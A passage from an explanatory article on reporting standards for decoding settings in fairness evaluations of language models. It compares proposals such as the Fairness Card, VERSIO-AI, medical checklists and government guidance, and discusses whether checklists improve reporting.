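The easiest remedy is to ask the researchers which settings they used. If they no longer know, testing a range of settings can sometimes put bounds on the missing result. Over the top-k values that Dhamala and colleagues tested, GPT-2's negative regard for Asian people ranged from 16.5% to 36.8%. Suppose an older study used the same prompts and classifier but did not report its top-k value. A new model with a rate of 12% would do better than GPT-2 at any of the tested values, but one with a rate of 25% might do better or worse. The bound fails if the older study used a top-k value outside the tested range or did not report its temperature either.

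Bounding the gap between two groups requires the gap at each setting, because each group's range of rates doesn't show which rates occurred together. In the temperature example, pairing the lowest rate for one group with the highest for the other would allow any gap from −1.5 to 17.3 points. But the two groups' rates rose together, and the gaps at the two ends of the temperature range were 11.0 and 4.8 points.

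Rerunning the older model at the new study's settings gives a stronger answer because the two results then differ only in the model, though it does not recover the original number. This is easy for GPT-2, whose weights are public, but impossible for a hosted model that its provider has withdrawn. Rerunning a mitigation also requires the method's code and enough tuning to test it fairly on the new model. *UniDetox* (2025) used DExperts as a baseline and found that it performed poorly on OPT-6.7B but better on other models.

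The last option is to leave the result out. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.1-8B to correct its biases reduced negative regard from 10.70% to 5.55%, averaged over all groups, but it excludes texts from other trained versions of the model because they used an earlier specification.

Exclusion is simple within one study because the researchers can generate new texts. In a review, it can introduce bias because papers that report their settings may differ in other ways from those that do not. A reviewer can check for this by calculating the result with and without the poorly documented papers, and by listing those left out.

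## Proposed reporting standards for decoding details

A reporting standard would have researchers record decoding settings before they publish, so that others don't have to ask for a missing setting afterward or test a range of values to bound its effect. Since 2022, researchers in fairness, software engineering and medicine have proposed such standards, and governments have issued guidance on some of the same points. Most of these proposals would improve disclosure, but few would require researchers to explain why a setting, such as a temperature of 0.7, suits their claim.

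### Two proposals from 2022

Dhamala and colleagues recommend that fairness studies test several decoding settings and document the details, but they do not specify which details, how many settings or how wide a range. Testing GPT-2 only at top-p 0.8 and 0.9 would follow this recommendation but miss the point, at about 0.65, where they found that the favored group switches between Christians and Muslims.

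Akyürek and colleagues propose a results table. Each row combines a prompt set with a temperature and an output length, and each column gives a metric as measured by one tool. Teams add rows for new prompt sets and columns for new metrics. A team with a debiasing method reports results before and after treatment, or adds the percentage changes.

Their example is the GPT-3 test described earlier, with two temperatures and two output lengths. It also compares the sentiment of texts about women and men, measured with VADER and with DistilBERT, a neural classifier. Across the four settings, the ratios of women's to men's average scores had these ranges:

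| Prompt set | VADER | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.19 to 1.27 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| HONEST | 0.98 to 1.07 | 1.17 to 1.39 |

A ratio above 1 means more positive text about women. On BOLD, the choice of tool affects the ratio more than the settings do. On HONEST, DistilBERT is instead the tool that favors women, and changing only the settings shifts its ratio by 0.22. Readers could not see these differences in a paper that reported only one row and one tool.

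The format gives ratios without the underlying values or margins of error, although the example uses only five texts per prompt. It has no place for top-p. The column for human ratings, which Akyürek and colleagues recommend for a subsample, is empty in their example. Because the number of combinations grows quickly, they advise researchers to choose a "plausible and representative subset" of settings for their application, but they do not ask researchers to report their reasons for the choice.

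### The Fairness Card

Vladimirova and colleagues propose a Fairness Card, a structured document that would accompany a model, a deployed system or a paper claiming improved fairness. Exploratory work would not need one. The card has eight mandatory fields:

1. The model and the system around it
2. Intended use
3. The harms in scope
4. The groups compared, including intersections such as Muslim women
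5. The evaluation protocol
6. Metrics and decision rules
7. Mitigations and their trade-offs
8. Monitoring after release

Decoding settings belong in the fifth field, along with seeds, the number of samples per prompt, the prompts and the treatment of refusals. Academic papers could use a shorter card that omits intended use and monitoring but keeps decoding settings and seeds. This shorter card also requires either a measure of uncertainty or the result for the worst-off group.

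Vladimirova and colleagues filled in two example cards. The card for their Qwen audit gives the temperature and top-p for both settings, a limit of 160 tokens and five seeds, under a heading that describes the reporting as exact. It omits the software version and the top-k and repetition penalty values that the model's configuration file sets. The other card describes an invented commercial chatbot, ToyChat-1.0, with temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, at most 256 tokens and ten samples per prompt.

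Neither card explains these values. The Fairness Card does require the threshold at which a model fails to be justified or registered in advance, and the Qwen card justifies its 5% threshold by calling it "deliberately lenient". The recommended robustness checks cover paraphrases, seeds and, where feasible, the classifier, but not temperature or top-p. A card could therefore be complete even if the study used only one temperature and did not explain the choice.

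A machine-readable settings file would suit any reporting standard. The researchers generated the Qwen card from such a file, written in the plain-text format YAML. If every study stored its settings this way, a journal's submission system could flag a missing top-k value, and a reviewer could sort hundreds of studies by temperature without opening them.

### Checklists from other fields

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test a named language model on an applied task. Item 12 covers sampling parameters and the number of runs. Other items cover the exact model version, the provider, the dates of testing, and the reasoning mode and effort.

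To enforce the checklist, they suggest that journals reject without review any paper that fails one of three core items: the exact model version, a claim about capability that fits the model tested, and the reasoning mode. A paper could meet all three in about two sentences. Item 12, which covers temperature, is not a core item, so a paper that omits its temperature would still reach reviewers. The second core item has little bearing on fairness studies, which rarely make claims about a model's capability.

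The proposal is unfinished. A companion document gives a different rule for rejection, based on the model version and the evaluation date, and Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two. They also expect public comments to change item 12.

The software engineering guideline by Korn and colleagues has 11 items, seven of them essential. None concerns decoding, because they based the guideline on conference reviewers' ratings of 11 practices, and reporting the temperature or top-p was not one of those practices. Five reviewers mentioned such parameters anyway in their free-text answers.

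Korn and colleagues consider it essential to give a reason for the prompt's structure or phrasing. Of the 89 reviewers whose answers they analysed, 55% agreed, and 51% of the 286 papers they examined already gave such a reason. Asking researchers to explain a methodological choice is therefore realistic, at least for prompts.

In medicine, two checklists appeared in 2024. TRIPOD-LLM extends an older guideline for studies of clinical prediction models, and MI-CLEAR-LLM sets minimum requirements for studies of how accurate language models are in healthcare. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) draws on both to score radiology papers. Its list includes temperature, top-p, top-k, two kinds of repetition penalty, the seed and the number of attempts. It also covers how researchers combined the answers from repeated attempts and whether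 they analysed agreement among those answers. This is the most detailed list of sampling settings among these proposals, but it has no entry for why researchers chose the settings.

Conference checklists are broader. According to a comparison by Vladimirova and colleagues, reproducibility checklists cover hyperparameters (settings that researchers choose) but not how fairness results change with them. The 2025 checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, includes questions about how authors chose their hyperparameters and whether they report error bars. NeurIPS rejects submissions without the checklist, but authors may answer "no" to a question. An author thinking about training could also answer "yes" to the hyperparameter question without considering top-p.

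### Government guidance

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests, and invited comments until March 31. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary.

In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, built on this draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under this guidance, evaluators should "document and justify" their choices of temperature, top-p and top-k. They should also report the reasoning effort, run several trials per test item and give a margin of error. Their logs should identify the model version, the provider and the exact version of the code. Evaluators should also record which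 settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final configuration.

The International Network advises scoring every model the same way, but it accepts that each may need different prompts and settings if the aim is to find out what each can do at its best. A fairness study that followed this advice would measure how fair each model can be under favorable conditions, which may differ from how fair it is for its users.

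The guidance mostly concerns capabilities. It excludes "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to respond in certain ways, such as how often it writes negative text about a group. The clearest official demand that researchers justify their decoding settings therefore does not formally apply to most fairness studies of text generation, although researchers can still follow it.

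A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, applies generalized linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and finds that, in many cases, the mixed models quantify uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. They can separate variation between test items from variation between repeated answers. Fairness studies that draw many texts from a few prompts need the same separation.

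### Most proposals require values but not reasons

| Proposal | Decoding settings named | Reason required | Sweep required | Uncertainty required | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhamala and colleagues, 2022 | "Decoding details", with no list | No | Recommended, with no range | No | None |
| Akyürek and colleagues, 2022 | Temperature, output length | No | Recommended | No | None |
| Fairness Card, 2026 | Decoding settings, seeds, samples per prompt | No | No | Yes; academic papers may give the worst group's result instead | Proposed as mandatory, with no named enforcer |
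| VERSIO-AI, 2026 | Sampling parameters, number of runs, reasoning mode and effort | No | No | No separate item | Proposed rejection without review, but not for item 12 |
| Software engineering guideline, 2026 | None | Only for prompts | No | No | Suggested for review forms |
| Medical checklists, as scored by Suh and colleagues | Temperature, top-p, top-k, penalties, seed, number of attempts | No | No | Agreement between repeated answers | Up to journals |
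| NeurIPS checklist, 2025 | Hyperparameters in general | How authors chose them | No | Error bars | Rejection if the checklist is missing |
| International Network, 2026 | Temperature, top-p, top-k, reasoning effort, number of trials | Yes | No, but a record of settings tried | Yes | None |

Only the last two proposals call for a reason for the chosen settings, and neither is specifically for fairness studies. Only the two oldest recommend a sweep, and no proposal requires both a reason and a sweep.

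These standards probably don't require reasons for decoding settings partly because a reviewer can see at a glance whether a paper gives a temperature, whereas judging a reason takes time and expertise. But the Fairness Card already requires reasons for thresholds, VERSIO-AI for the choice between cheaper and more capable versions of a model, and the software engineering guideline for prompts. Extending the requirement to decoding would add one line to each.

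### A sample record

A fuller record could look like the following example, in which the study and both models are invented. The researchers ask whether chat models write less favorable job references for Muslim applicants than for Christian applicants when users leave the settings unchanged. They use 200 matched prompts per group.

| Field | Open model | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Weights released June 3, 2026 | Dated version, August 20, 2026 |
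| Method | Random sampling | Random sampling by the provider |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 1, the only value the provider allows |
| Top-p, top-k, repetition penalty | 0.8, 20, 1.05 | Not disclosed |
| Reasoning effort | Model has no reasoning mode | Medium |
| Source of defaults | Configuration file supplied with the weights | Provider's documentation; a test request with temperature 0.2 returned an error |
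| Length | At most 300 tokens | At most 4,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together |
| Text scored | Whole answer, without the prompt | Whole answer, without the prompt or reasoning |
| Samples | 10 per prompt, 2,000 per group | 10 per prompt, 2,000 per group |
| Seeds | 1 to 10 | Provider accepts no seed |
| Software | vLLM 0.11.0, 16-bit precision | Provider's own interface, with no intermediary |
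| Dates of testing | October 6–7, 2026 | October 6–8, 2026 |
| Refusals | Reported by group and kept in the total | Reported by group and kept in the total |
| Reason | The claim concerns people who run the model with its supplied settings | The claim concerns customers who keep the default effort |
| Range tested | Temperatures 0.3 and 1 with the other values unchanged; temperature 1 with no truncation or penalty | Low and high effort |
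| Margin of error | 95%, from the gaps for individual prompts | 95%, from the gaps for individual prompts |

This reason supports claims about users who keep the default settings, but not about a company that runs the open model at temperature 0.2. The open model's run at temperature 1 without truncation is the closest match to what is known of the hosted model's sampling, so it best suits a comparison of the two models at similar settings.

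"Not disclosed" is more useful than a blank, because a blank could also mean that the researchers forgot to fill it in. The test request is similarly useful because it shows that the provider rejects other temperatures instead of silently ignoring them, as OpenRouter does for some models.

How a study counts refusals can change its result. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 requests about group A and writes 18 negative references among the other 90. For group B, it refuses none and writes 20 negative references. As a share of answers, both groups are at 20%. As a share of all requests, A is at 18% and B is at 20%. Both calculations are valid, but readers need to know which one the researchers used. The 10-point difference in refusal rates is also a finding.

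### Objections to a standard

Vladimirova and colleagues discuss the worry that a card would encourage compliance for show and make questionable measures look objective. They reply that the card standardizes disclosure but leaves the definition of fairness open, so disagreements stay visible. This reply works especially well for decoding, because a temperature of 0.7 means the same thing to people who disagree about what counts as a stereotype.

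Researchers can still fill in a form without giving useful information. Someone who reports only "top-p 0.9" could truthfully tick a box saying that the paper reports decoding settings, so a form should have a separate space for each setting. A space for the reason is harder to make useful, because researchers could simply write "we used standard values." A reviewer could reject that answer by asking which other values it rules out. The omissions in the Qwen card show that even careful researchers benefit from a fixed list.

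Reporting decoding settings takes almost no work, but sweeping across them can require many more generated texts. The main test in the sample record needs 4,000 texts per model, and repeating it in full at the other settings would add 12,000 for the open model and 8,000 for the hosted one.

A sweep can use fewer texts than the main test. Suppose about 10% of the references are negative and the true gap varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 10 points. With ten texts per prompt, the margin of error on the average gap is about 2.3 points. With two, it is about 4.4 points, which is less than double. Using two texts per prompt, the open model's sweep would need 2,400 additional texts instead of 12,000. This smaller sweep could detect a large change in the gap, but not a small one.

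A standard could also require a sweep only when a paper claims that its result holds beyond the settings it tested. The International Network leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize. For decoding, reporting the values and the reason for choosing them should take priority over running a sweep, because it takes little effort.

Companies may refuse to reveal their training data, system prompts or safety filters. But outside researchers know which settings they sent, and a company can disclose its decoding settings without disclosing the rest. The ToyChat card, for example, omits the model's weights and part of its system prompt but lists its sampling settings in full. That card is invented, however, and some real companies may regard their sampling methods as a trade secret.

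Vladimirova and colleagues accept that a card cannot make an audit reproducible if the provider changes the model or its filters without notice. The card is then useful mainly for showing readers which parts of the result nobody outside the company can check.

**Selective choice of settings.** A team can pick flattering final settings and still disclose them fully. In the earlier example of a sweep, the true gap was 5 points at all 25 settings, but the smallest estimate would average only about 1.1 points. A team could publish that estimate with a complete and accurate record of the setting that produced it.

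Vladimirova and colleagues recommend uncertainty intervals, results for the worst-off group and prompt families that stay fixed across model versions. These measures help with prompts and groups, but they do not constrain the choice of temperature. Requiring teams to give a reason for the temperature they chose helps somewhat, though a team can invent one after seeing the results.

The International Network offers better protection by recommending both the record of discarded settings and preregistration, in which researchers fix their methods before collecting data. It also tells evaluators to tune settings on one set of test items and report results on another. On the second set, the team in the example would probably measure a gap near 5 points.

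Vladimirova and colleagues defend a separate reporting standard for fairness studies, even though decoding affects every test that scores generated text. They argue that the problem is more acute for fairness because the result is a comparison between groups. A small change can turn apparent equality into a disparity even when average performance stays the same. Fairness results also depend on contested choices, such as which harms to count and how to define the groups. Vladimirova and colleagues concede that a separate standard would be less urgent if large studies found that fairness conclusions were stable across prompts, decoding settings and classifiers.

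The objection is mostly right about decoding alone. A record of temperature, top-p and seeds would look the same for a math test, and the International Network's general guidance is stricter than the Fairness Card because it requires a justification. But general guidance lacks a breakdown by group of refusals, answers cut off by the token limit, and the levels behind each gap.

A general decoding record with a few additional lines for fairness would cover both needs. Gringras and Salahshoor similarly designed VERSIO-AI as a small addition to existing medical guidelines. Civil rights groups also saw value in improving general guidance, and their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible and suggested ways to expand it.

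### Do checklists improve reporting?

The most direct evidence comes from radiology, where Suh and colleagues scored 246 studies published between November 30, 2022 and the end of 2024. They compared the studies published before TRIPOD-LLM came out on July 25, 2024 with the rest.

| What the study reported | Before (124 studies) | After (122 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Any sampling setting, such as temperature or seed | 17 (13.7%) | 24 (19.7%) |
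| Number of attempts | 34 (27.4%) | 22 (18.0%) |
| Exact model version | 33 (26.6%) | 35 (28.7%) |
| Full prompts | 64 (51.6%) | 37 (30.3%) |

The paper gives the share of later studies that reported a sampling setting as 19.4%, but 24 out of 122 is 19.7%. Only the fall in reporting of full prompts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Reporting of sampling settings rose by 6 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight decline to a doubling.

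This comparison is a weak test of the checklists. The later period lasted only five months, and many of its papers were probably written before TRIPOD-LLM existed. Some were published before MI-CLEAR-LLM appeared on September 12. The comparison shows that publishing a checklist did not transform reporting within months, but it provides little evidence about the effect over several years.

The fall in full prompts suggests that reporting habits also change for reasons unrelated to checklists, since checklists that call for prompts are unlikely to have made researchers less likely to publish them. In software engineering, Korn and colleagues found that reporting improved slightly over time before their guideline existed, with the typical paper in each year following between 4.5 and 6 of its 11 items. Researchers who simply compare papers from before and after a checklist could therefore credit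 it with an improvement that was already under way, or miss a benefit hidden by a general decline.

Korn and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their guideline improves research. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028, but they note that attributing any change to the adoption of VERSIO-AI would require a separate causal study. Neither the radiology comparison nor the software engineering audit covers fairness papers or tests a journal policy of refusing to review a paper until its decoding record is complete.
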